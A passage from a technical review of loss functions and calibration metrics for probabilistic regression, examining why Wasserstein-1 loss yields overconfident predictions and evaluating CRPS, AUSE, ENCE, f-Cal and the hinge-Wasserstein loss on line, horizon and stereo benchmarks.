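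Gneiting and Raftery give a second formula for CRPS: the expected distance from the prediction to the label, minus half the expected distance between two independent draws from the prediction. The first term is W1 against the label. The second lowers the score according to the prediction's spread, and *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) explains that this stops a model from minimising the score by collapsing to a point. For the truthful report, the second term is 12.6, which reduces the score from 25.2 to 12.6. A spike has no spread, so its score stays at 18.

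Other plausible-looking rules fail in the same way as W1. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the linear score, which rewards the probability given to the value that occurs, without taking its logarithm. The best prediction under the linear score puts all the probability on the mode, while W1 favors the median and the squared 2-Wasserstein loss favors the mean. All three are linear in the predicted probabilities, and a linear loss always has an optimum with all the probability on one value.

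### A proof that W1 is strictly proper

Xiong and colleagues nevertheless offer a proof that W1 on bins is strictly proper. They assume, for contradiction, that two different distributions have a W1 of zero. But if the distributions differ in some bin, their cumulative sums must also differ somewhere, so the sum of the gaps is positive.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that W1 is zero at the true distribution and positive everywhere else. This corresponds to the table's third column, where the network gets the full distribution as its target. Any distance between distributions has this property. So does the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, although Gneiting and Raftery list the score built on it as improper. Properness depends on the average loss over labels drawn from the true distribution, which the second column shows. There, a spike has a loss of 18, lower than the true distribution's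 25.2.

Xiong and colleagues know of the finding by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues that Wasserstein distances generally fail with a finite number of samples. They answer that their own distributions are discrete and that they use W1. The claim still fails for the mirror pixel, whose distribution is discrete, with only two values, and whose loss is W1. W1 also fails a condition that Gneiting and Raftery take from the statistician Leonard Savage. If a symmetric distance comes from a proper scoring rule, then for two possible outcomes it must depend linearly on the squared difference between the two probabilities. If 80 pixels has true probability *p* and predicted probability *q*, W1 is 60 × |*p* − *q*|. The excess of CRPS over its minimum is 60 × (*p* − *q*)², which meets the condition.

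The proposition applies when a dataset supplies full distributions as targets. For single labels, plain W1 was severely overconfident in Xiong and colleagues' own experiments, which agrees with the calculation and not with the proposition.

### Biased gradients

Bellemare and colleagues reached the same conclusion by analysing training. Stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly computing how the loss on a few sampled labels would change with each parameter, then adjusting the parameters slightly. This works if the sampled gradients average out to the gradient of the loss one wants to minimise, but for W1 they don't.

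Their proof needs only a variable with two outcomes, like the mirror pixel. Let the true probability of 80 be 0.3 and the network's be *q*. Gradient descent on the true W1 moves *q* towards 0.3 from either side. But the gradient for a single label has the same strength at every *q*, so the 70% of labels at 20 outweigh the 30% at 80, as they did with soft-argmax, and *q* falls to zero. Bellemare and colleagues describe such results as deterministic solutions to stochastic problems.

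Several labels per input would help, but a small number can still produce wrong probabilities. If a dataset had *m* labels for every pixel and training compared the prediction with their histogram, the best *q* would be the median share of 80s among *m* labels. For the mirror pixel, this is 50% with two labels, 33% with three, 20% with five and the correct 30% with ten. More lopsided odds require more labels to prevent the collapse into certainty. Bellemare and colleagues show that with odds of 90 to 10, even five labels per input lead to complete certainty. In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, where the true distribution was uniform between 0 and 1, a few evenly spaced spikes scored better than the correct distribution with up to 25 observations.

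Larger batches do not make up for having only one label per input. A batch of 1,000 pixels contains 1,000 different inputs with one label each, and the loss compares each prediction with its own label before averaging. Pooling the labels of similar pixels before computing the loss would work, but it would require knowing in advance which pixels are alike.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed replacing W1 with the Cramér distance, the integral of (F − G)², which differs from CRPS only by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction. Its gradient contains the label's step function, while the gradient of W1 contains only the sign of the gap F − G. Averaged over labels, the step functions give the true cumulative distribution, but the signs don't give the sign of the average gap. Bellemare and colleagues proved that among distances formed by raising the gap to some power, only the square has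 unbiased gradients.

In their first experiment, the possible outcomes were 0, 1 and 10, and the model had to give 1 and 10 the same probability, so it couldn't match the target exactly. Minimising the true W1 and the Cramér distance led to similar compromises. When W1 was computed from one sample at a time, the model put most of the probability on 0. Measured by the true W1, this result was even worse than the one from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which doesn't account for the distances between outcomes.

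A second experiment used real data with one label per input. A small network used 90 numerical features of a song to predict the year it was written, giving a probability for each year from 1922 to 2011. Training with the Cramér distance gave the lowest root-mean-square error, 8.89 years, which was about the same as that of earlier networks that minimised squared error directly. Training with W1 was slower and gave significantly worse results.

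"The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients" also suggests that the bias may cause a lack of variety in generated images. In its experiment, networks filled in the right half of a face from the left half, and each training input again had one recorded answer. A network trained with a Wasserstein loss produced nearly identical completions every time, while one trained with a version of the Cramér distance varied the hair and the background. The bias is probably not the whole explanation, because other researchers reported in 2016, before Wasserstein image generators existed, that some image generators ignored their random input.

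### Mixing W1 with cross-entropy

Bellemare and colleagues mention two earlier groups who needed a mixture of Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler losses to get good results, which they suggest is because of the bias. Such mixtures are common again in language models, which write numbers digit by digit. The motive, as Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, is that cross-entropy penalises confusing 3 with 4 as heavily as confusing 3 with 7. One remedy is Number Token Loss, which in one version adds W1 between the predicted digit and the correct one. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes it as an auxiliary objective, so cross-entropy remains part of the training.

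Mixing W1 with NLL prevents a complete collapse, because NLL becomes infinite when a possible answer has no probability, but the mixture still distorts the odds. Suppose a language model has to write the mirror pixel's disparity, and the first digit is 2 with probability 70% and 8 with probability 30%. If NLL and W1 have equal weight, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the 8 a probability of about 9%.

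Zuo and colleagues propose a loss that is quadratic in the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. They present it as a way to make training smoother around the correct value, and they judge it mainly by how often the model gets the number exactly right. They don't discuss another advantage, which is that the loss's expected value over sampled labels is lowest at the true probabilities, by the same argument as for CRPS. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* that CRPS itself can be used for numbers written in digits, with unbiased gradients from a few sampled thresholds.

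### When softmax meets W1

In the song experiment, the network trained on W1 did worse than the Cramér network even on W1 against the test labels, the quantity it was trained to minimise. A similar thing happened when Bellemare and colleagues trained an image model on about 200,000 faces. Bias alone can't explain this, because a network trained on a loss with its minimum in the wrong place should still reach low values of that loss. Something must also have gone wrong in the search for the minimum.

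A likely cause is the softmax, the usual last step of a network that predicts bins. It is the same exponential formula that soft-argmax uses, with raw scores *z*ₖ in place of negative costs. Xiong and colleagues derive the gradient of W1 against a label *y* through this step:

∂W1/∂*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ × (|*k* − *y*| − W1).

Here W1 is the current loss, the average distance from the prediction to the label. Training raises the scores of bins closer to the label than this average and lowers the scores of bins farther away. But the factor *p*ₖ scales each correction by the bin's current probability.

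If the correct bin has almost no probability, its correction is almost zero, however large the loss. If one wrong bin has nearly all of the probability, the average distance nearly equals that bin's distance, so the bracket is close to zero for that bin and *p*ₖ is close to zero for all the others. The label then barely changes the prediction, even though nearly all of the probability is on a wrong answer.

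Suppose the label is 80 and the network has split its probability evenly between 20 and 80. The gradient of the Wasserstein loss on the score for 80 has size 0.5 × 30 = 15. If the network instead puts 0.99 on 20 and 0.01 on 80, the gradient shrinks to 0.01 × 59.4, or about 0.6, although the loss has nearly doubled. With NLL, the size of the gradient on the correct score is one minus the probability of the label, so it grows from 0.5 to 0.99. It doesn't shrink because the logarithm's derivative, 1/*p*ₖ, cancels the factor *p*ₖ that the softmax introduces.

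Although CRPS has no such cancellation, its gradient also fades when the network is confidently wrong. But CRPS pulls the mirror pixel towards 0.7 and 0.3, where the gradients are large enough to learn from, while W1 pulls it towards a spike, where they vanish. W1 therefore drives the network into certainty, and the vanishing gradient makes a wrong answer hard to correct. If the song network ended in a softmax, as such networks usually do, early certainty about a wrong year could explain its poor W1.

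To remedy this, Xiong and colleagues replace the exponential with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(*z*)), and divide by the sum as before, an approach they take from earlier work on disparity distributions. For large scores, softplus grows linearly instead of exponentially. If the bin at 20 has a score of 10 and the bin at 80 has a score of 1, softmax gives odds of about 8,100 to 1, and a label of 80 then produces a gradient of only 0.007 on the correct bin's score. With softplus, the odds are less than 8 to 1 and the gradient is about 3.4.

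Softplus makes extreme probabilities harder to reach, but it doesn't help the network move away from them once it gets there. For the same probabilities, its gradient is never larger than that of softmax, because it replaces the factor *p*ₖ with one that is at most as large. The loss is also still lowest when all the probability is in the median bin, so the measured benefit was small. In Xiong and colleagues' stereo experiments with plain W1, switching to softplus lowered AUSE, a measure of how badly the reported uncertainty ranks predictions by their actual error, from 19.4 to 18.1 over all pixels and from 27.5 to 27.2 at edge pixels. The change at edge pixels is well within the variation between training runs.

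## Measuring overconfidence when each input has only one label

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a value of 20 pixels and 0.3 to a value of 80 pixels at one mirror pixel, and the label is 80. This label can't show whether the probabilities are right, because an 80 could also occur if the true odds were 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. Wibbeke and colleagues call true predictive uncertainty "inherently unobservable". Researchers therefore pool the labels of many inputs.

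Some errors stay hidden even in a large pool of pixels. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.7 to the value 20 at each of 1,000 pixels. If that probability is correct at every pixel, about 700 of the labels should be 20. But we would also expect about 700 if the true probability were 0.9 at half of the pixels and 0.5 at the other half. Distinguishing these cases requires a feature of the images that separates the two halves, in addition to the labels.

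### Coverage and calibration curves

Coverage tests one interval at a time and should match that interval's nominal level. But Cai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching*, treat higher coverage of a 95% interval as better. On one dataset, their method covered 97.0% of the true disparities and a rival covered 95.4%, which is closer to the target. On another dataset, their method covered 98.9%, which suggests underconfidence.

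The interval score combines coverage with width, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the label falls outside the interval. At the mirror pixel, an interval from 20 to 80 scores 60. An interval from 18 to 22 has a width of 4, but it misses the 30% of labels at 80 by 58 pixels, so its average score is 4 + 0.3 × 20 × 58 = 352.

A calibration curve tests all levels together. For each pixel, the evaluator computes the predicted probability of a value at or below the label. If the network is calibrated, this probability is below 0.1 at 10% of pixels, below 0.2 at 20%, and so on. Plotting the observed shares against the nominal levels should then give a diagonal line. The calibration error in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* is a weighted sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the diagonal.

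The curve can reveal mean collapse. Under the Gaussian with mean 38 and standard deviation 27.5, a label of 20 has a cumulative probability of 0.26 and a label of 80 has one of 0.94. Over many mirror pixels, the curve stays at 0 up to the 26% level, jumps to 70%, and stays there until the 94% level. The one-σ interval showed almost no sign of the problem, since it covered 70% of labels instead of 68%. But if only 5% of the test pixels are mirror pixels and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the pooled curve stays within about 2 percentage points of the diagonal.

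Opposite errors can also cancel, as Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) warn in *UfM*. Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed, and a network reports half the correct standard deviation at half of the pixels and twice the correct one at the others. Then 74% of labels in the first group and 99.5% in the second fall below the predicted 90th percentile. The pooled figure is 87%, so the network looks only slightly overconfident.

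The obvious remedy is to check subgroups separately. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) describes group calibration, which requires calibration within each of several subsets chosen in advance, and a stricter version that requires it within every sufficiently large subset. For stereo, an evaluator could at least separate edge pixels from smooth surfaces and near objects from distant ones. Each subset still needs many labels. Wibbeke and colleagues found that calibration measures became unstable on datasets with fewer than 500 to 1,000 samples.

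### Comparing errors with reported standard deviations

Many networks output only a mean and a standard deviation, so evaluators often compare the standard deviation with the size of the errors. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts predictions into bins by their predicted standard deviation. It compares the root-mean-square error in each bin with the root of the average predicted variance, then averages the relative gaps across bins. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE after testing 13 measures on 26 datasets.

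However, ENCE also has a serious gap. It compares only the size of the errors with the size of the reported uncertainty, so it can't detect when the value reported as most likely never occurs. At the mirror pixel, the Gaussian centred on 38 has a root-mean-square error and a reported standard deviation that both equal 27.5, so its ENCE is zero even though 38 never occurs.

Comparing actual errors with reported uncertainties can reveal a standard deviation that is too small, which is the more common fault. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, looked for this fault in networks that estimate depth from a single image, most of which were trained by reconstructing images instead of on depth labels. They divided the actual error by the reported uncertainty and scaled the median so that a calibrated Gaussian would give 1. On the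 driving dataset KITTI, every uncertainty estimate they tested was miscalibrated, with ratios from about 0.6 to 6. MonoProb, a network that reports its uncertainty in metres, had a ratio of 1.94.

That average hid large differences with distance. MonoProb's errors were more than three times its reported uncertainty in the nearest depth range. Multiplying all its standard deviations by one constant could correct the middle distances but left too little uncertainty for near and far pixels. Kim and Huang also tried a separate constant for each level of reported uncertainty. This reduced the calibration error across those levels from 0.30 to 0.06 but the error across distances only from 0.19 to 0.14, so a network can be calibrated at every level of its own uncertainty and still be overconfident about nearby objects.

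Kim and Huang point out that two measures, ARU and RMSU, give better scores to overconfident networks. Both compare each reported standard deviation with the size of the error at the same pixel. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the number closest to their sizes on average is the median size, 0.67. A network therefore scores best by reporting a standard deviation that is a third too small. When Kim and Huang enlarged MonoProb's standard deviations to about the right size, its ARU worsened from 0.067 to 0.088.

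### NLL and CRPS

NLL and CRPS avoid this problem. Both are strictly proper, so a test set with one label per image is enough to compare two networks, even if the true probabilities are unknown. They don't show how far the better network is from the true probabilities, because the lowest possible score depends on the unknown noise in the data. A perfect prediction at the mirror pixel has an NLL of 0.61, but the same score might be poor on a wall with no ambiguity.

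Both scores also mix accuracy with uncertainty. The table compares three networks whose errors follow a bell curve.

| Network | Typical error (px) | Reported standard deviation (px) | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and calibrated | 4 | 4 | 2.81 | 2.26 |
| Accurate and overconfident | 1 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| Accurate and calibrated | 1 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.56 |

The overconfident network does better than the inaccurate one on both scores, although its predicted uncertainty is half what it should be. This ranking is reasonable for choosing a predictor, but it doesn't measure overconfidence. Sudhakar and colleagues therefore consider NLL most informative for comparing methods with similar depth predictions.

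CRPS is also rather insensitive to errors in the predicted width. In the table, halving the standard deviation raises it by only 8%. Wibbeke and colleagues shrank all standard deviations by 10% and counted the change as detected if a measure worsened by at least 3%. Proper scoring rules generally failed this test, while measures based on calibration levels passed almost every time. But for a bell curve, a 10% reduction should raise CRPS by only about 0.3%. The score worsened, as it should, but by less than the threshold.

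In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and most proper scores improved. They regard this as a flaw in the scores. But they had created the predictions by adding random errors to the true values, so the multiplication also shrank those errors, and some of the altered predictions may have been better.

Rare, very large errors affect NLL much more than coverage. If the predicted standard deviation is 1 pixel, errors of 3 and 60 pixels each count as one miss of a 95% interval, but their squared-error terms in the NLL are 4.5 and 1,800, and their CRPS values are about 2.4 and 59. This probably explains some results from Sudhakar and colleagues, who tested depth networks on 100 indoor video sequences unlike the training data. An ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, had an NLL of 1.33, compared with 3.51 for a single network trained to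 report both kinds of uncertainty. Their depth accuracy was similar, and their quantile calibration errors, 0.18 and 0.16, differed by less than the margin of error.

### Sparsification and AUSE

Sparsification answers a more practical question: if a system throws away the predictions with the highest reported uncertainty, how much does the average error of the rest fall? Take six pixels:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
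|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error (px) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Reported standard deviation (px) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The average error is 4 pixels. Ranking the pixels by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, except for F, which has the largest error but only the third-largest uncertainty. The evaluator removes pixels from highest to lowest reported uncertainty (E, then D, then F, and so on) and recomputes the average error after each removal. Removing them from highest to lowest actual error instead gives the oracle curve, which is the best any ranking could do.

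| Pixels removed | Average error, by reported uncertainty | Average error, oracle | Gap divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

AUSE is the area between the two curves. With six pixels, it is the average of the last column, about 0.14. The error rises between the first and second removals because D is removed before F, which has a much larger error.

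The last column follows the formula in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, which divides both curves by the average error of the whole dataset. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026), a study of robots that estimate each other's positions from camera images, omits this division. The same six pixels have an AUSE of 0.575 pixels under its formula, so values from different papers are often not comparable. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) adds that AUSE has no clear upper bound and is meaningful only in relative terms.

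Dividing all six standard deviations by ten doesn't change the order of removal, so AUSE is still 0.14. But the interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction, which should cover about 95% of true values, now covers none of the six pixels, down from five. Because rescaling doesn't change the order, MonoProb's AUSE was also the same, 0.034, before and after Kim and Huang corrected the scale of its uncertainty.

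AUSE can also favour mean collapse. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* tested this on artificial data in which each input had two equally likely answers, one on each of two curves. An ensemble that output a single Gaussian predicted the midpoint with a wide spread. An energy-based model, which can represent several peaks, learned both curves.

| | AUSE | Calibration error | NLL |
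|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one peak between the curves | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.81 |
| Energy-based model, both peaks | 0.582 | 0.002 | −0.65 |

The ensemble's AUSE is almost perfect because its predictions are wrong by a predictable amount. It predicts the midpoint between the curves, which always misses by about half the distance between them, and the spread it reports is about as large. A model that picks one curve is almost exactly right half the time and wrong by the full distance otherwise, and the input doesn't show which. Even the distribution that generated the data had an AUSE of 0.518. A low AUSE therefore means the size of the error is predictable, which is useful for filtering but is only weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

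In a stereo test from the same paper, adding noise to the images raised the average disparity error from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels and more than doubled NLL. Yet AUSE improved from 0.159 to 0.099, and calibration error improved too. AUSE improved partly because it is divided by the average error, which had grown. Without that division, the area between the curves grew from about 0.16 to 0.54 pixels.

### Which number counts as the uncertainty

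Sparsification needs one uncertainty score per prediction, but a network with bins outputs a whole distribution. For a baseline stereo network, Cai and colleagues list three ways to compute a score from the same probabilities: the variance, the entropy and the negative of the confidence. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the bins, and confidence can be the height of the tallest bin. These can disagree when the distribution has two peaks:

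| Predicted distribution | Variance | Entropy | Tallest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 at 20 px, 0.3 at 80 px | **756** | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 at 20 px, 0.5 at 30 px | 25 | 0.69 | **0.5** |
| 0.6 at 20 px, 0.1 each at 28, 30, 32 and 34 px | 31 | **1.23** | 0.6 |

The most uncertain output, shown in bold, is different for each score. Variance depends on how far apart the possible answers are, so it suits a network that returns the mean and a user who wants to avoid large errors. The height of the tallest bin is the probability the network assigns to its most likely answer, regardless of how far away the alternatives are. Entropy also ignores distance, and it rises when a peak spreads over several neighbouring bins. If a study reports AUSE for only one of these scores, the result depends on the choice of score as well as on the network.

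### When ranking and calibration disagree

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of good ranking with poor coverage in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*. Their network splits each output into a magnitude and a direction. The direction should have length 1, and the uncertainty score is its deviation from that length multiplied by the magnitude. They tested the method on indoor depth images with added noise, after rescaling each method's uncertainty by a constant to bring its coverage as close as possible to the nominal levels.

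| Method | Rank correlation with error | Coverage at 2σ (target 95%) | Coverage at 3σ (target 99.7%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping | 0.54 | 88.0% | 91.7% | 0.216 |
| Ensemble | 0.47 | 92.8% | 97.6% | 0.184 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | 90.3% | 96.5% | 0.065 |
| Evidential learning | 0.14 | 92.5% | 98.8% | 0.061 |

The new method has the best ranking but the worst calibration error. More than 8% of its errors exceed three times the standard deviation it reports, when only 0.3% should. Evidential learning, which trains one network to report both kinds of uncertainty, shows the reverse pattern. On data from a semiconductor factory, the new method's rank correlation was 0.76 and no other method exceeded 0.13, but its coverage at three standard deviations was again the lowest. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the weak coverage but also list superior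 calibration among their contributions.

Some of the confusion comes from using "calibration" to describe ranking. *SA-ResGS* (2026), which reconstructs 3D scenes, uses AUSE to evaluate "uncertainty calibration", but describes it as measuring how well regions of high uncertainty match regions of large error. *Implicit Virtual Leader* uses a calibration error to measure what it calls calibration fidelity, and AUSE to measure filtering utility. Separating the two seems better, because a robot that only discards its worst measurements needs a good ranking, while one that weights measurements by their variance also needs the variances to have the right magnitude.

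Whether a method appears to work can depend on the measure used. When Wibbeke and colleagues applied four correction methods to models for 16 real datasets, the results improved on at least one measure and worsened on another in nearly every case. They warn that researchers could pick whichever measure makes their method look best. Reporting coverage at several levels, a strictly proper score and AUSE, with separate figures for edges and distances, would make such selective reporting harder.

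### Can a loss on single samples produce calibration?

All these measures of calibration pool many predictions. Bhatt and colleagues argue that training must do the same, because no loss applied to individual samples can achieve calibration. They note that an engineer calibrates a sensor such as a laser scanner by measuring the same known distance many times and fitting a distribution to the errors. A neural network usually gets only one label for each image, so there are no repeated errors to fit.

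f-Cal makes errors from different images comparable by subtracting the predicted mean from each label and dividing by the predicted standard deviation. If the predicted means and standard deviations are correct and the noise is Gaussian, the results follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. f-Cal measures how far the results in each training batch are from this distribution and adds that distance to the ordinary loss. On KITTI depth, this reduced the calibration error of a network trained with NLL by a factor of about 30, while the depth error rose by about 2%. For object detection on KITTI, one version cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.12, but the detection score fell from 54.5 to 48.0.

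Bhatt and colleagues are right that calibration is a property of groups, since a single report paired with a single label can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. But the loss doesn't have to compare samples with each other. Training already averages the loss over samples, and the average of a strictly proper loss is lowest when every report gives the true probabilities, which makes the reports calibrated in every subgroup.

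The batch constraint is the weaker requirement. If the depths in a dataset followed a bell curve with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 8, a network could predict that same curve for every pixel and satisfy f-Cal without using the images. The ordinary loss has to prevent this. f-Cal can also miss errors that cancel out in a calibration curve, because it too pools all the pixels in a batch.

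Still, their experiments show that a proper loss didn't produce calibrated networks in practice. On the KITTI depth test, the network trained only on NLL had an NLL of 2.40, while the best f-Cal network had 2.00, and f-Cal also lowered NLL on both detection datasets. These results suggest that the networks trained only on NLL were overconfident because they failed to minimise the loss on new images, not because the loss has its minimum in the wrong place.

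## The hinge-Wasserstein loss and its experiments

While f-Cal adds a second term to the ordinary loss, Xiong and colleagues changed the Wasserstein loss itself. Their hinge-Wasserstein loss lets a network express some uncertainty by not penalizing small amounts of probability in the wrong bins. In their experiments, the networks' uncertainty estimates ranked errors better than with plain W1, and accuracy clearly fell only at larger margins. The loss still doesn't have its minimum at the true probabilities.

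### Subtracting a margin

If an image gave no evidence at all, the right output would be an equal probability of 1/*K* in each of *K* bins. Plain W1 penalises every trace of such doubt, because the label rewards probability in one place only. Xiong and colleagues therefore exempt small probabilities, using a fixed margin γ. If the network gives bin *k* a probability of *p*ₖ, the loss takes three steps:

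1. Subtract the margin from every bin and set negative results to zero: *p̃*ₖ = max(*p*ₖ − γ, 0).
2. Divide by the total so that the remainder adds up to 1: *p̄*ₖ = *p̃*ₖ / Σ *p̃*ⱼ.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance to the target *q*: loss = W1(*p̄*, *q*).

The target can be a single label or a full distribution. Only the loss uses the trimmed probabilities, and the network still outputs the original *p*.

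Suppose the label is 20 pixels, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to that bin and 0.01 to each of ten bins around 80. Plain W1 is about 0.1 × 60 = 6 pixels. With a margin of 0.01, the ten bins drop to zero, the bin at 20 becomes 1, and the loss is zero. If the network instead puts the whole 0.1 into one bin at 80, that bin keeps 0.09 out of a remaining 0.98, and the loss falls only to 5.5 pixels.

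The name comes from the hinge loss of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, which also stops penalising examples past a margin. Xiong and colleagues normally set γ to 1/*K*, which is 0.01 for 100 bins, and interpret this as allowing a random guess. Under the formula as written, an exactly uniform output then leaves zero in every bin, so the second step divides zero by zero. Larger margins make this a practical problem. An untrained network gives its bins roughly equal probabilities, so with 100 bins and a margin of 0.015, few bins start above the margin. The others contribute no gradient, and Xiong and colleagues give this as the reason training suffers when the margin is too large.

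### Two lines and one label

The first experiment uses artificial images, so that the true distribution is known. Each image shows one or two straight lines on a noisy background, and a small standard network (ResNet18) predicts a line's slope and offset, with 100 bins for each. The training set has 2,000 images with one line and 2,000 with two. Xiong and colleagues labelled one randomly chosen line in each two-line image. They also trained a network on labels that included both lines, to see how well plain W1 performs with the full distribution.

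Because the network treats slope and offset as independent, it can output two slopes and two offsets, but not which slope belongs to which offset. Its best estimate may therefore combine the slope of one line with the offset of the other.

The table gives results on 500 test images with two lines, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy is measured as the area under the curve (AUC) of the cumulative error histogram, where the error is the largest vertical gap between the predicted and true lines. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for the other columns. AUSE uses entropy as the uncertainty score. AUC and AUSE are multiplied by 100.

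| Loss | AUC | Slope AUSE | Offset AUSE | Slope CRPS | Offset CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain W1, one label | 46.36 | 90.49 | 69.67 | 8.72 | 9.42 |
| Hinge, margin 0.005 | 48.52 | 70.17 | 53.26 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Hinge, margin 0.01 | 49.00 | 63.47 | 52.52 | 6.80 | 7.04 |
| Hinge, margin 0.015 | 39.80 | 21.97 | 28.38 | 9.52 | 9.27 |
| Plain W1, both lines labelled | 46.88 | 19.89 | 19.49 | 4.71 | 5.20 |

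CRPS is more informative here than on ordinary data because Xiong and colleagues compare each prediction with both lines at once. The score therefore measures the distance from the true distribution, and a perfect prediction would score zero.

At the usual margin of 0.01, every measure improves, including accuracy. Slope AUSE falls by 30% and slope CRPS by 22%, but the network trained on both lines still does much better. At 0.015, the network becomes much better at ranking its errors, and slope AUSE drops to 21.97, nearly as good as with both lines labelled. But its probabilities move further from the truth, and slope CRPS rises to 9.52, which is worse than plain W1. AUC also falls, from 49.00 to 39.80.

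The result at margin 0.015 also depends on smoothing the labels. Xiong and colleagues spread the target's probability in a narrow bell curve around the label instead of putting it all in one bin. In *Supplementary Material for the Paper*, Xiong, Jonnarth and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment without smoothing. At margin 0.015, slope AUSE was 69.43 instead of 21.97, and AUC fell to 21.52. But plain W1 ranked its errors better without smoothing. Its slope AUSE was 62.73, about the same as the hinge achieved at 0.01 with smoothing, though its CRPS was worse, at 10.1. Some of the hinge's apparent gain over plain W1 therefore comes from smoothing making plain W1 worse at ranking its errors.

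For NLL, the supplement has only plots of predicted entropy. A good network should predict higher entropy for two-line images than for one-line images. With NLL, the entropy for many two-line images was as low as for typical one-line images, and with plain W1 the two groups were hard to tell apart. The hinge loss separated them better, though not completely. Individual predictions at margin 0.01 often had a peak for each line, except where the lines were so similar that the peaks merged.

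In an early version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs, which involve epistemic uncertainty. They trained on 1,500 single lines within 30 degrees of horizontal and tested on steeper ones. With the hinge at 0.015, the predictions for nearly all the steep lines had high entropy. With plain W1 and NLL, the entropies ranged from low to high, so the networks made confident predictions for many of the steep lines.

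### Horizon lines

For real photographs, Xiong and colleagues used Horizon Lines in the Wild, with 100,553 training images and 2,018 test images. Each photograph has only one label, so they could not compute CRPS against a full distribution. The comparison includes NLL, which is the usual loss for this task, and an ensemble of five networks trained with NLL. The figures for all margins are in the supplement.

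| Loss | AUC | Slope AUSE | Offset AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 64.13 | 44.30 | 51.47 |
| Five NLL networks | 66.83 | 39.50 | 48.00 |
| Plain W1 | 64.40 | 100.40 | 153.70 |
| Hinge, margin 0.01 | 66.60 | 49.88 | 78.49 |
| Hinge, margin 0.0125 | 65.64 | 39.75 | 64.68 |
| Hinge, margin 0.015 | 64.24 | 29.18 | 69.41 |
| Hinge, margin 0.0175 | 62.32 | 29.05 | 37.34 |
| Hinge, margin 0.02 | 62.72 | 26.97 | 30.82 |
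| Hinge, margin 0.025 | 62.00 | 32.45 | 31.11 |

Plain W1 is as accurate as NLL, but its uncertainty estimates are worse than random ones. Discarding predictions at random leaves the average error of the rest unchanged, which gives an AUSE somewhat below 100. The AUSE of 153.70 for the offset means that the error rose as the evaluators removed the predictions the network was least confident about.

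The hinge undoes most of this damage. At a margin of 0.02, both AUSE values are about 40% lower than with NLL, and AUC is 1.4 points lower. Xiong and colleagues call the drop in AUC a minor loss of accuracy, which seems fair.

However, 0.02 is twice the usual margin of 1/*K*. At 0.01, the hinge network is more accurate than the NLL network but ranks its errors worse on both slope and offset. No margin in the table beats NLL on all three measures. Up to 0.015, the offset AUSE is higher than NLL's, and from 0.0175, the accuracy is lower. Choosing a better margin requires validation images, but the published comparison uses the test photographs, so it slightly overstates how well the best margin performs.

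The offset results are also unstable. At margin 0.02, the early version of the work listed an offset AUSE of 16.80, while the later version lists a mean of 30.82. At 0.0225, the later mean is 38.83, with a standard error of 11.14. The trend across margins is convincing, but the experiments don't convincingly establish exactly which margin is best.

The ensemble of five NLL networks has the highest accuracy in the table and slightly better AUSE than a single NLL network, but it requires five times as much computation. Xiong and colleagues suggest combining ensembles with their approach, since an ensemble can average networks trained with any loss.

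### Stereo

The stereo experiment uses Scene Flow, a synthetic dataset with about 35,000 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs. Xiong and colleagues used the network from Garg and colleagues, which is built on PSMNet. They trained it five times per setting and scored edge pixels separately. "Neighbourhood labels" in the table are artificial distributions built from the disparities of nearby pixels.

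| Final step and labels | Loss | Mean error, all (px) | AUSE, all | Mean error, edges (px) | AUSE, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one label | Plain W1 | 0.98 | 19.4 | 3.05 | 27.5 |
| Softmax, one label | Hinge, 0.01 | 0.99 | 18.7 | 3.05 | 26.4 |
| Softplus, one label | Plain W1 | 1.00 | 18.1 | 3.05 | 27.2 |
| Softplus, one label | Hinge, 0.01 | 0.98 | 16.4 | 3.04 | 23.1 |
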